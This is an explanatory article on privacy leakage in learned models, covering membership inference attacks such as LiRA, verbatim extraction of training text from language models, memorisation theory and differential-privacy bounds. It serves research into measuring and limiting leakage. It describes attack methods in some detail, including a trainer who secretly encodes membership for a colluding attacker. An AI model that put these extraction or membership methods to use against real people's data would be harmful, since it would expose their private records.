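# Accuracy and privacy leakage in learned models: is there a trade-off?

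## What accuracy, overfitting, memorisation and leakage mean, and how they are measured

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a set of *training records*, such as photographs, passwords, hospital files or web pages. The aim is to predict well on records outside that set. But the model can retain traces of particular training records, and someone with access to the model can sometimes use those traces to work out whose data went in or to recover a passage of text word for word. Researchers use *leakage* to mean whatever a model's outputs or weights let someone learn about particular training records beyond what they could learn from the general population.

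The last part of that definition excludes what a model reveals about people in general. Suppose a model trained on hospital files shows that carriers of some gene need a lower dose of a drug. This finding applies to every carrier, including people who were never patients at the hospital, and it would still hold if any one patient's file had been left out. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, where they count only what an attacker can learn about people in the training data beyond what the same attacker could learn about anyone else.

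The question of whether models that generalise well leak more or less has two readings, because "generalises well" has two meanings. It can mean high *held-out accuracy* (also called test accuracy), which is how often the model is right on data from outside its training set. It can also mean a small *generalisation gap*, which is performance on the training data minus performance on held-out data. For example, suppose Model A gets 100% of its training records and 90% of new ones right, while Model B gets 82% and 80%. Model A has the higher held-out accuracy, but its gap is ten percentage points and Model B's is two.

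Suppose Model A leaks more. Someone who takes "good generalisation" to mean a small gap will report that it protects privacy, while someone who takes it to mean high accuracy will report, from the same two models, that it reduces privacy.

### Overfitting, in accuracy and in loss

A model *overfits* when it fits its training records better than new records from the same source. The size of this generalisation gap depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or loss. Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, while *loss* also reflects confidence. For a classifier, loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer has a loss near zero and a hesitant right answer has a larger one. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting as the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, with both averages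 also taken over the random choice of training set.

Two models can look similarly overfitted by the gap between training and test accuracy, yet differ greatly in the ratio of test loss to training loss. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With an ordinary training recipe, accuracy was 99.9% on training images and 93.6% on test images, a gap of about six points, but the average loss was 71 times as high on test images. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the accuracy gap only to about five points, but cut the loss ratio to 1.9.

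### Membership inference as a game

The standard test for leakage is *membership inference*, which means using a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Membership itself can be sensitive, because someone whose record was used to train a model of a disease probably has that disease. It is also about the least an attacker could learn, which makes it convenient to measure.

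Yeom and colleagues set the test up as a game. A referee draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it. The referee then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker, who also has access to the model, guesses which kind of record it is. Over many rounds, the attack's *true-positive rate* is the share of members it flags as members, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members it flags as members. The *membership advantage* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An attacker who ignores the model flags both groups equally often, so its advantage is zero.

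Member and non-member records must come from the same population. If the members were web pages from 2022 and the non-members were pages from 2024, an attacker could tell them apart by looking for dates, and the score would not measure what the model leaks.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) points out that what the game measures also depends on what the referee holds fixed between rounds. If the training set, model and record are all new each round, the result describes the training procedure on average. If one model is fixed, the result describes that particular model, such as one a company is about to release. If one record is fixed and the models are new, the result describes how exposed that record is, which is what the person behind it would want to know. If the referee fixes both the record and the rest of the data,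 choosing them to make leakage as high as possible, the game comes close to measuring what differential privacy limits (discussed below). Success rates from different games therefore can't be compared directly as measures of leakage.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack uses loss. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker picks a threshold and labels every record whose loss falls below it as a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. They trained it on 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, its guess of "member" was right only 48% of the time. It was far better at identifying non-members, since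 every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member.

The trouble is that some images are easy. Any decent classifier gives a clear photograph of a horse a low loss, whether or not it trained on that photograph. So the attacker needs to know what to expect for this record in particular. *LiRA*, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues built to fix the problem, finds out by retraining:

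1. Gather data from the same population as the target model's training data, and train many *reference models* (or shadow models) on random halves of it. With 256 of them, 128 train on any given record and 128 do not.
2. Feed the record to every reference model and note the probability $p$ that each gives to the correct label. Convert it to the score $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities do not.
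3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from the models that did not. This takes four numbers, two means and two variances.
4. Feed the record to the target model, take its score $\phi$, and compare how likely that score is under each curve:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

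5. Flag the record as a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

A made-up example shows how this differs from a plain loss threshold. Suppose the target model gives the correct label of two images a probability of 98.9%, which is a score of 4.5. Both images have the same loss, so a loss threshold would treat them alike. The first image is odd. Reference models trained on it have an average score of 5, and those not trained on it average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is about 400, which is strong evidence of membership. The second image is easy. Models trained on it average 5 and the others average 4.5, with the same standard deviations. The ratio is about 0.9, so the attacker learns almost nothing about membership.

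LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test at a given false-positive rate beats a threshold on the true ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces each model to a single score and assumes the scores are normally distributed. It is still the usual benchmark. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it as widely seen as the closest practical estimate of a record's real vulnerability, with the computation needed for retraining as the main obstacle to routine use. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 reference model in six minutes, but a large language model would take far longer. They also offer a less computationally demanding version that uses only models that never trained on the record, and checks whether the target's score is surprisingly high for a non-member. On their data, it caught at most a fifth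 fewer members than the full attack.

### Why average success misleads

Researchers used to report an attack's average accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members, or its *AUC*, which is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). Carlini and colleagues argue against both measures by comparing two hypothetical attacks on a million people. Attack A identifies 1,000 of them with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, even though Attack A exposes 1,000 people and Attack B is useless. AUC has much the same weakness, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those at which the attacker wrongly flags half of all non-members.

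The generalisation gap is also an average. Suppose Model B from the start of this section has 50,000 training records, including 100 unusual ones that it gets right only because it trained on them. Those 100 records add only 0.2 percentage points to its training accuracy, and therefore to the gap, even though an attacker might be able to identify every one of them as a training record.

Researchers therefore now usually report the *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only a tiny share of non-members, often 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured average accuracies of 59.4% for the loss threshold and 63.8% for LiRA, a modest difference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the loss threshold found 0.0% of members and LiRA found 8.4%.

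In counts, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA at that setting flags 2,100 members and 25 non-members. Nearly 99% of its accusations are correct. But an attacker in the wild rarely faces a pool that is half members. Mix the same 25,000 members into 2,475,000 outsiders, so that members make up 1% of the pool, and the same attack flags 2,100 members and 2,475 outsiders. Now most of the accusations are false. Writing $\pi$ for the share of members in the pool,

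$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Jebreel and Sánchez think evaluations should report this figure, and they add a practical complication. A real attacker cannot tune the threshold on the target model, because that would require knowing who the members are, and has to borrow a threshold from the reference models. When they did this against their less overfitted CIFAR-10 model, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the rate they actually got averaged 0.033%. Precision averaged 98% in a half-member pool and 67% where members were 1%.

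This is a fair objection to claims about what an attacker can prove about a named person, but a weaker one to using the true-positive rate as a measure of the model, because the false-positive and false-negative rates don't depend on how rare members are.

Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the procedure twelve times, changing only the random seed. At the strictest setting, LiRA flagged 4,833 different images across the runs, but only 367 of them were flagged in every run. The overall ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Exposure therefore depends partly on the record and partly on chance in training, so a list of "vulnerable records" from a single run may be unreliable.

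### Memorisation and extraction

"Memorisation" is a loose word, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a precise version of it. Take a record $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, from a training set $S$. Its *memorisation score* is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big(f_{\text{with}}(x_i) = y_i\big) - \Pr\big(f_{\text{without}}(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{with}}$ is a model trained on all of $S$, and $f_{\text{without}}$ is a model trained the same way on $S$ without record $i$. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The score is how much more often models predict the record's label when they trained on it than when they did not. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", models trained on it might answer "truck" every time and other models 2% of the time, for a score of 0.98. For an ordinary cat photograph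 with the right label, the rates might be 100% and 97%, for a score of 0.03.

For a fixed record, the memorisation score is the advantage of an attacker in the membership game who flags the record as a member whenever the model labels it correctly. The score's first term is this attack's true-positive rate, and the second is its false-positive rate. The score doesn't measure the model's confidence, so LiRA may still identify a record as a member when its score is zero. This can happen when models label the record correctly whether or not they trained on it, but are far more confident when they did.

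Computing the score directly requires retraining many times without each record in turn, which for 50,000 records means millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that every record was missing from roughly 30% of the models. They could then use the same set of models to estimate the score for every record, by comparing the models trained with that record to those trained without it. This took 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with 100 classes, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. The resulting estimates apply to a training set 70% the size of the full one.

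Language models can leak more directly, by reproducing their training text, and getting a model to do so is called *extraction*. In the usual test, the tester splits a training document into a prefix and a suffix, each perhaps 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. Most testers have the model choose the most likely token at every step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method misses some text that the model can reproduce. In one example, the model matched 36 tokens of the suffix and then chose a wrong one, because the correct token was only its second choice. With the random sampling that real chat products tend to use, the same model produced the full suffix 16.2% of the time. If a single attempt succeeds with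 probability $p_z$, then $n$ attempts succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p_z)^n$, so fourteen attempts would give a 90% chance of extracting this suffix.

Extraction is the easiest of these measures to explain to a court or a newspaper, but it can succeed without leakage. A model may complete a stock legal phrase without having seen the particular contract it came from. A model may also leak membership even when extraction fails. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that extraction and membership inference can identify different records.

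### Differential privacy

All the measures so far depend on a test that somebody has thought of and run. *Differential privacy* is a limit on every possible attack, and it applies to the training procedure, not to any one finished model. A procedure $A$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single record, and every set $Y$ of possible outcomes,

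$$\Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in Y]$$

Swapping one person's record can therefore change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Gaboardi's *Differential Privacy Beyond Global Sensitivity* sets out the looser version usually used for neural networks, which adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side. Adding noise during training is the common way to achieve this version.

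Let $Y$ in the inequality be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The true-positive rate is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members. In the pool of 25,000 members that is about 68 people, compared with the 2,100 that LiRA found against the unprotected model. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee does not rule out an attack that finds almost every member. Yeom and colleagues prove a corresponding limit of $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ on membership advantage. This limit is about 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but it is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.7, because an advantage cannot exceed 1.

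An attack gives a lower bound on leakage, which a better attack may later raise. Epsilon gives an upper bound, which can be very high. A model can look bad on one measure and good on the other. Carlini and colleagues had early evidence that training with an epsilon too large to give a meaningful theoretical guarantee may still stop LiRA at low false-positive rates.

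## Proofs that link the generalisation gap to leakage

The generalisation gap puts a lower bound on leakage, because an attacker can turn it directly into a membership inference attack. Yeom and colleagues prove this for any loss that cannot exceed some number $B$. Their attacker looks at the model's loss $\ell$ on a record, answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, and otherwise answers "member". The membership advantage of this attack is exactly

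$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{expected loss on new records} - \text{expected loss on training records}}{B}$$

The proof is simplest with 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so $B = 1$. The attacker calls a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly. The true-positive rate is therefore the model's training accuracy, and the false-positive rate is its test accuracy. The difference between the two rates is the generalisation gap. The argument is the same for other bounded losses, with the average of $\ell/B$ in place of the error rate.

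If a model has 99% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the attack flags 99% of members and 80% of non-members, so its advantage is 0.19. In a pool that is half members, it correctly classifies 99% of the members and 20% of the non-members, so its overall accuracy is 59.5%.

This attack is weak against a named person because it wrongly classifies four in five non-members as members. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at low false-positive rates. If the attacker could see only whether each answer was right, the best possible attack on this model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would find 0.12% of members.

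Squared error in regression has no upper limit, so Yeom and colleagues treat it separately. They assume that the model's errors follow a normal distribution, with a larger spread on new records than on training records, and that the attacker knows both spreads. The attacker's advantage then depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. It is zero when the spreads are equal, about 0.32 when the spread on new records is twice that on training records, and close to 1 when the ratio is very large.

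### A floor on leakage, not a ceiling

The theorem gives the advantage of one attack, and other attacks may do better, so the gap divided by $B$ is a lower bound on the advantage of the best attack. Later papers sometimes use wording that suggests an upper bound. For example, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, cite Yeom and colleagues for the claim that the expected gap is "the fundamental theoretical bound on the power of loss-based" attacks. If "bound" means an upper bound, the claim is wrong, even for attackers who see only the loss.

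Suppose, for example, that a model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% on every training record and 99% on every new one. Its accuracy is 100% on both, so the accuracy gap is zero. The losses are 0.001 and 0.010, and if the loss is capped at 10, the theorem's attack has an advantage of 0.0009. But an attacker who sets a threshold anywhere between the two losses identifies every member with no false alarms, which is an advantage of 1.

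The difference is large in real models too. Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, so its accuracy gap was at most eight points and the floor at most 0.08. Their attack, LiRA, had an average accuracy of 63.8%, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.28. Across many models, attack success tends to rise with the gap, but *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports up to tenfold differences in attack success between models with the same gap.

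*Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) shows that, when members and non-members are equally likely, the best attack's advantage equals the *total variation distance* between two distributions: the trained model paired with one of its training records, and the trained model paired with a fresh record. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here it is also the largest difference in average value between training records and new ones that any score between 0 and 1 could show. The loss divided by $B$ is one such score, but another may show a larger difference.

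Aubinais and colleagues also prove that some models with a very low training loss expose their members completely. They consider regression problems where the value to be predicted is continuous and includes random noise. If training continues until the loss on every training record is practically zero, the attacker need only check whether a record's loss is practically zero, since a new record will almost never fit that well. Linear regression with more features than records is an example, because the fitted model passes exactly through every training record. The proof doesn't require large errors on new records, so the best attack would be nearly perfect even if the generalisation gap were arbitrarily small.

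### A model that generalises well and reveals its members

Yeom and colleagues give a more deliberate counterexample, in which the person training the model colludes with the attacker. It works as follows:

1. The trainer and the attacker share a few secret keys. With a key, either of them can turn a record's input into a scrambled input that looks like noise, along with a random-looking label.
2. The trainer builds a model that returns the matching label for the scrambled version of each training record. On every other input it behaves like a normally trained model.
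3. To test a record, the attacker scrambles it with each key, submits the results to the model, and answers "member" only if all the labels match.

With ten classes and three keys, a non-member passes by luck about once in a thousand times, so the advantage is about 0.999. Ordinary test records almost never coincide with a scrambled input, so accuracy and the generalisation gap barely change. For 50,000 training records and inputs of only 64 bits, the theorem allows these coincidences to add less than one part in a hundred trillion to the gap. (There is a further small term for the chance of drawing the same record twice.)

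The proof allows the trainer to output any program that behaves this way. To test whether an ordinary neural network could do the same, Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers on the original images plus three scrambled versions of each. Test accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were large enough, the attack had an advantage of at least 0.9 on all three datasets. It worked about equally well on the larger MNIST networks, whose generalisation gap was below two points, and the larger CIFAR-100 networks, whose gap was 80 points or more.

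Neither high held-out accuracy nor a small generalisation gap guarantees privacy. The gap measures average behaviour on ordinary records, but a model can store membership information in its responses to inputs that no ordinary test set contains. This kind of leak is deliberate sabotage, so it is not evidence that honest training leaks in the same way. The risk matters most to people who train on private data using code or a cloud service from an unknown supplier.

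### Why differential privacy does give a ceiling

Differential privacy rules out the colluding scheme, because a mismatched label in that scheme proves that the record was not in the training set, and no outcome can prove this when $\varepsilon$ is finite.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, derive a tighter ceiling on membership advantage than the $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ of Yeom and colleagues. Take $\delta = 0$. They start from the limit already given, $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}$, and add a second one by applying the definition to the outcomes that make the attacker say "non-member":

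$$1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

Rearranging the two inequalities and adding them together gives

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

With a nonzero $\delta$, the numerator becomes $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the ceiling is 0.05, so no attack can exceed 52.5% accuracy on a pool where half the records are members. At $\varepsilon = 2$, where the older formula gives no useful limit, the ceiling is 0.76, or 88% accuracy. The new ceiling applies even if the attacker knows every other training record, and *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that an attack can reach it in some cases.

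Differential privacy limits the expected generalisation gap for a related reason. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) sets out the argument, which it describes as folklore. When one training record is replaced with a fresh one, the retrained model has never seen the original record, so its loss on that record is a held-out loss. Under differential privacy, for a loss between 0 and 1, the swap changes the expected loss on that record by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, so the expected gap cannot exceed this amount.

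With $\delta = 0$, this is the same formula as the older ceiling on advantage, and it is just as uninformative at $\varepsilon = 2$. The theorem from the start of this section gives a tighter bound, because it shows that the gap divided by $B$ is the advantage of an attack, so the ceiling of Humphries and colleagues also applies. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is then at most 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.76 at $\varepsilon = 2$.

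An expected gap is an average over many training runs, so the gap in a single run could be larger. Dwork and colleagues' main contribution is a guarantee for a single run. With $\delta = 0$, about 7,200 independently drawn records and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average loss on the training set differs from the expected loss on new data by more than 0.1 in at most 1% of runs. This $\varepsilon$ is very small for a neural network, and the noise it requires reduces accuracy. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) acknowledges that privacy strong enough for this kind of argument may be impractical.

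The limit on the attacker's advantage also assumes that the records are drawn independently from one population. Humphries and colleagues consider a model trained on patients from one hospital, with patients from other hospitals as the non-members. Even if the attacker doesn't know which hospital supplied the data, the model may reveal it, because the training records share local patterns. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record but not what thousands of similar records reveal together. When Humphries and colleagues split real datasets into artificial clusters and trained on one, existing attacks could achieve perfect membership inference despite differentially private training.

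They say this is not a flaw in differential privacy. It is also partly a different kind of leakage from the one defined earlier, because the attacker learns about a group and then infers that a person belongs to it. Leaving a patient's record out of the training set would have done little to stop an attacker from identifying the patient's hospital, though the patient may not care about this distinction.

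Coarse data can limit leakage without any added noise. Aubinais and colleagues show that if records come in a limited number of distinct kinds, no training procedure can leak much once there are enough records. For 101 equally common kinds and 10,000 records, their formula caps the advantage at 0.05. Each kind then appears about a hundred times, so one person's presence is hard to detect. With a million equally common kinds and still only 10,000 records, the formula gives no useful limit, and photographs or long documents are much more varied than that.

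### From averages to single records

The gap in these theorems is an average over records. Dorseuil and colleagues calculate it for one record at a time, in linear regression with $n$ training records and $p$ features. They hold one record fixed and treat the others as random draws from a normal distribution. They then compare the squared error on the fixed record when the model trains on it with the squared error when the model does not. Two properties of the record determine the difference:

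- Its *leverage*, $h$, measures how unusual its features are. It is the squared distance of the features from the average record, in units that take account of how much each feature varies and how the features move together. The average leverage is $p$.
- Its *residual*, $r$, is how far its actual value lies from the value that the true underlying relationship predicts. Dorseuil and colleagues call this the structural error.

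To a first approximation, the record's expected gap is

$$\frac{2\,r^2\,h}{n-p}$$

Training on a record pulls the fitted line towards it, which reduces the record's error by a fraction of roughly $h/(n-p)$ and its squared error by about twice that fraction. A record with a large residual but ordinary features moves the line little, because many neighbouring records also constrain the fit. A record with unusual features that already lies on the true line has little error to remove. The gap is therefore largest for records with both unusual features and a large residual, and for any given record it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

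Suppose there are 10 features and 10,010 training records, and the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary record with a leverage of 10 and a residual of 1 has an expected gap of 0.002. Suppose we also add a record whose features lie ten times as far from the average, which makes its leverage 1,000, and whose residual is 10. Its gap is 20 by the approximation and about 17 by the exact formula. This record adds less than 0.002 to the average gap over all the records, which stays under 0.004. The average squared error on new data is about 1, so an overall gap this small would not make anyone suspect a problem.

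The paper's formulas for the two loss distributions also give the advantage of the best attack that uses the loss. This is about 0.01 against the ordinary record and about 0.87 against the unusual one, which means the attacker would be right about 93% of the time on the unusual record.

More data reduces both the gap and leakage, but leakage falls more slowly. An attacker's signal depends on how far membership shifts the error compared with how much the error varies from one training run to the next, and this variation also shrinks as the dataset grows. In the linear model, the ratio of shift to variation is roughly $r\sqrt{h/(n-p)}$ when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts a record's gap by a factor of about 100 but the attacker's signal by only about 10. Aubinais and colleagues prove general limits for models computed from averages of the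 data, including ordinary linear regression, and these limits also shrink at the slower rate, $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The formula is exact only for linear regression with normally distributed data. Dorseuil and colleagues adapted it to neural networks by applying it to the final layer, which is linear in most designs, and checked the resulting scores against LiRA with 200 reference models. On CIFAR-10, the top-scoring 5% of training images included about 63% of the 1% most exposed to LiRA. Ranking images by loss alone caught 54%, and picking at random would catch 5%. On CIFAR-100, the new score caught 37% and loss caught 24%. The new score did better than loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was a text classifier in which only the final layer was trained, where the new score caught about 9% of the most exposed records and loss caught 11%.

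## Proofs that high accuracy can require memorisation

The proofs so far start from a generalisation gap or a privacy guarantee and derive limits on leakage. Other proofs start from held-out accuracy and show that, for some problems, any learning algorithm that comes close to the best achievable accuracy must retain information about particular training records.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, sought to explain why image and text classifiers often get 95–100% of their training records right but only 50–80% of new ones. To fit so many training records, they must fit mislabelled and unusual ones, which the standard account of learning treats as noise that a well-tuned learner should ignore. Feldman argues that classifiers fit these records because a learner can't tell which unusual ones are worth keeping.

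### Records that are the only one of their kind

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many kinds of record. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, and together the rare ones form the *long tail*. In the simplest version of the model:

1. There are $N$ kinds. The learner knows roughly what range of frequencies to expect, but not which kind has which frequency.
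2. All records of one kind have the same label, and the labels of other kinds are little help in predicting it.
3. The learner receives $n$ records and must label new ones from the same mixture.

If a kind appears exactly once in the training set, the learner cannot tell from that record whether the kind's true frequency is about $1/n$ or nearer $1/n^2$. In the first case, memorising its label is worthwhile, because about one future record in every $n$ will be of that kind. In the second, the kind will almost never appear again.

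In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from $n/2$ kinds with frequency $1/n$ each, and the other half from $n^2/2$ kinds with frequency $1/n^2$ each. With 50,000 training records, about 34,000 will be the only one of their kind. About 9,000 of these come from the more frequent group, and their kinds make up 18% of future data. The kinds of the other 25,000 make up about 0.001%. A learner that could tell the two groups apart could ignore those 25,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. A learner that can't has to memorise all 34,000 to get the benefit of the 9,000. Most of the memorised records therefore add almost nothing to accuracy, though each may still expose the person it came from.

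The theorem puts a price on every once-seen record that a learner leaves unfitted, meaning that the trained model gets its label wrong:

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of once-seen records left unfitted}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. If $q$ is the unknown frequency, then

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[q^2(1-q)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)^{n-1}\right]}$$

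A kind with frequency $q$ appears exactly once with probability $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$, so the formula averages $q$, giving more weight to frequencies likely to produce a single appearance. The proof relies on labels carrying no information about frequencies in this model. The learner's expected error is therefore a sum over all kinds, in which each term is the chance of a wrong label multiplied by the kind's expected frequency given the training data. For a kind seen once, the expected frequency is $\tau_1$, and the learner can reduce the chance of error to zero by repeating the label it saw.

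Suppose there are 50,000 training records, 5,000 of them the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is half of $1/n$. A learner that gets all 5,000 wrong loses

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{0.5}{50{,}000} = 0.05$$

or five percentage points of accuracy. If it guesses among ten classes instead, it gets about 500 of them right and loses 4.5 points.

These numbers are plausible for long-tailed data. Feldman works out the case of a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 records, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and 17% of the records are each the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that only guesses on the once-seen records has an error about seven percentage points higher.

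Rarity alone doesn't make memorisation necessary. Feldman also proves that if no kind has a frequency anywhere near $1/n$, a learner can ignore every record of a kind it has seen only once and lose at most about $1/n$ in total accuracy, which is 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 records. Larger losses come from kinds that are rare enough to appear only once but common enough to turn up again.

### Wrong labels, and the link to the generalisation gap

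The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. If a record is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best evidence available of the correct one. If annotators assign a fifth of all labels at random, the benefit of fitting a record seen once is still at least four fifths of what it would be with clean labels. A learner that fits such records will therefore memorise some mistakes. This reason for memorising does not apply to a wrong label on a common kind of record, because the other records show what the label should be.

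Feldman's theorem also implies that the two meanings of "generalises well", high held-out accuracy and a small generalisation gap, can conflict. The memorisation score defined earlier, averaged over the training set, equals the expected gap apart from a difference that is usually below $1/n$. In the Zipf example, the best possible learner gets every training record right and 15% of new ones wrong, so its gap is 15 points. By the theorem of Yeom and colleagues, an attacker can achieve a membership advantage of at least 0.15 against it. Any learner with a much smaller gap on this problem must have lower held-out accuracy, a sign that it has missed part of the tail.

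Limiting memorisation also lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. In a problem with ten classes and 5,000 kinds, Feldman caps every memorisation score at 0.5. The cap reduces accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 records and about 3.5 points with 10,000. If a dataset combines two populations of these sizes, the smaller one loses more than twice as much accuracy. Differential privacy also caps memorisation, so it has a similar effect.

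The theorem has two important conditions. The first is that the learner can't predict the once-seen label from the rest of the data, since otherwise it would get the record right without memorising it. The second is that fitting a record also changes the model's answers on similar records, because no two real photographs are identical. In principle, someone could alter any classifier so that it mislabels exactly its own training images, and its test accuracy would barely change. Feldman therefore assumes that a learner's answers on a training record and on new records of the same kind tend to agree, and he attributes less error to an unfitted record when the agreement is weak. He proves that agreement is strong for some linear classifiers in high dimensions, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks. Feldman and Zhang later tested the account directly by retraining image classifiers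 with selected records removed.

### When a learner must keep irrelevant details

A label drawn from ten classes carries just over three bits of information and may reveal little about the person behind the record. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result. It constructs problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode, in the finished model, essentially all the information in a large subset of its training records, even when most of that information is irrelevant to the task. The problems are simple variants of two familiar tasks, predicting the next symbol in a sequence and assigning records to labelled clusters.

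A made-up example shows how a learner can need irrelevant details. Suppose each record has 1,000 yes/no features. Records of the same kind always agree on 100 of them, and the other 900 are each set by a coin toss. The learner has seen one record of a certain kind and doesn't know which 100 features define it. A new record of that kind will match the stored one on about 550 features. A record of another kind will match it on about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the two averages are about three standard deviations apart. If the learner keeps only half the features, the averages fall to 275 and 250 and the standard deviation to about 11, so the gap shrinks to just over two standard deviations. Any feature the learner discards might be one of the 100, so discarding features lowers accuracy, even though 900 of the 1,000 have nothing to do with the kind.

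More records of the same kind would reduce the need to memorise, because the learner could identify the features they share. As in Feldman's model, this need arises from kinds that appear only once or a few times in the training data.

The result applies to any training algorithm and any type of model, so a better architecture wouldn't avoid it. But it concerns how much information the model contains, and an attacker might not find a practical way to extract that information. Brown and colleagues did successfully attack logistic regression and neural network classifiers, using synthetic data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether settings like those in the proofs carry over to more typical data.

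### Rare features in new combinations

Feldman's calculation counts only how much a memorised record helps with future records of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that memorising a record can also help with combinations the learner has never seen.

In this model, each record contains a few features from a very large set, in which some features are common and most are rare. The value to predict is a weighted sum of the features present, plus random noise. The learner has far more features than records, and picks the smallest set of weights that fits the training data as closely as possible.

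Most records contain at most one rare feature. The learner can estimate the weights of the common features accurately from many other records. Subtracting their contribution from the value of a record with one rare feature leaves only the rare feature's contribution and noise. One appearance is therefore enough to estimate the rare feature's weight, with an error roughly equal to the noise in that record, which has variance $\sigma^2$. When a test record combines $t$ features that each appeared once in training, the expected squared error is at most about $t\sigma^2$. For two such features and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.02.

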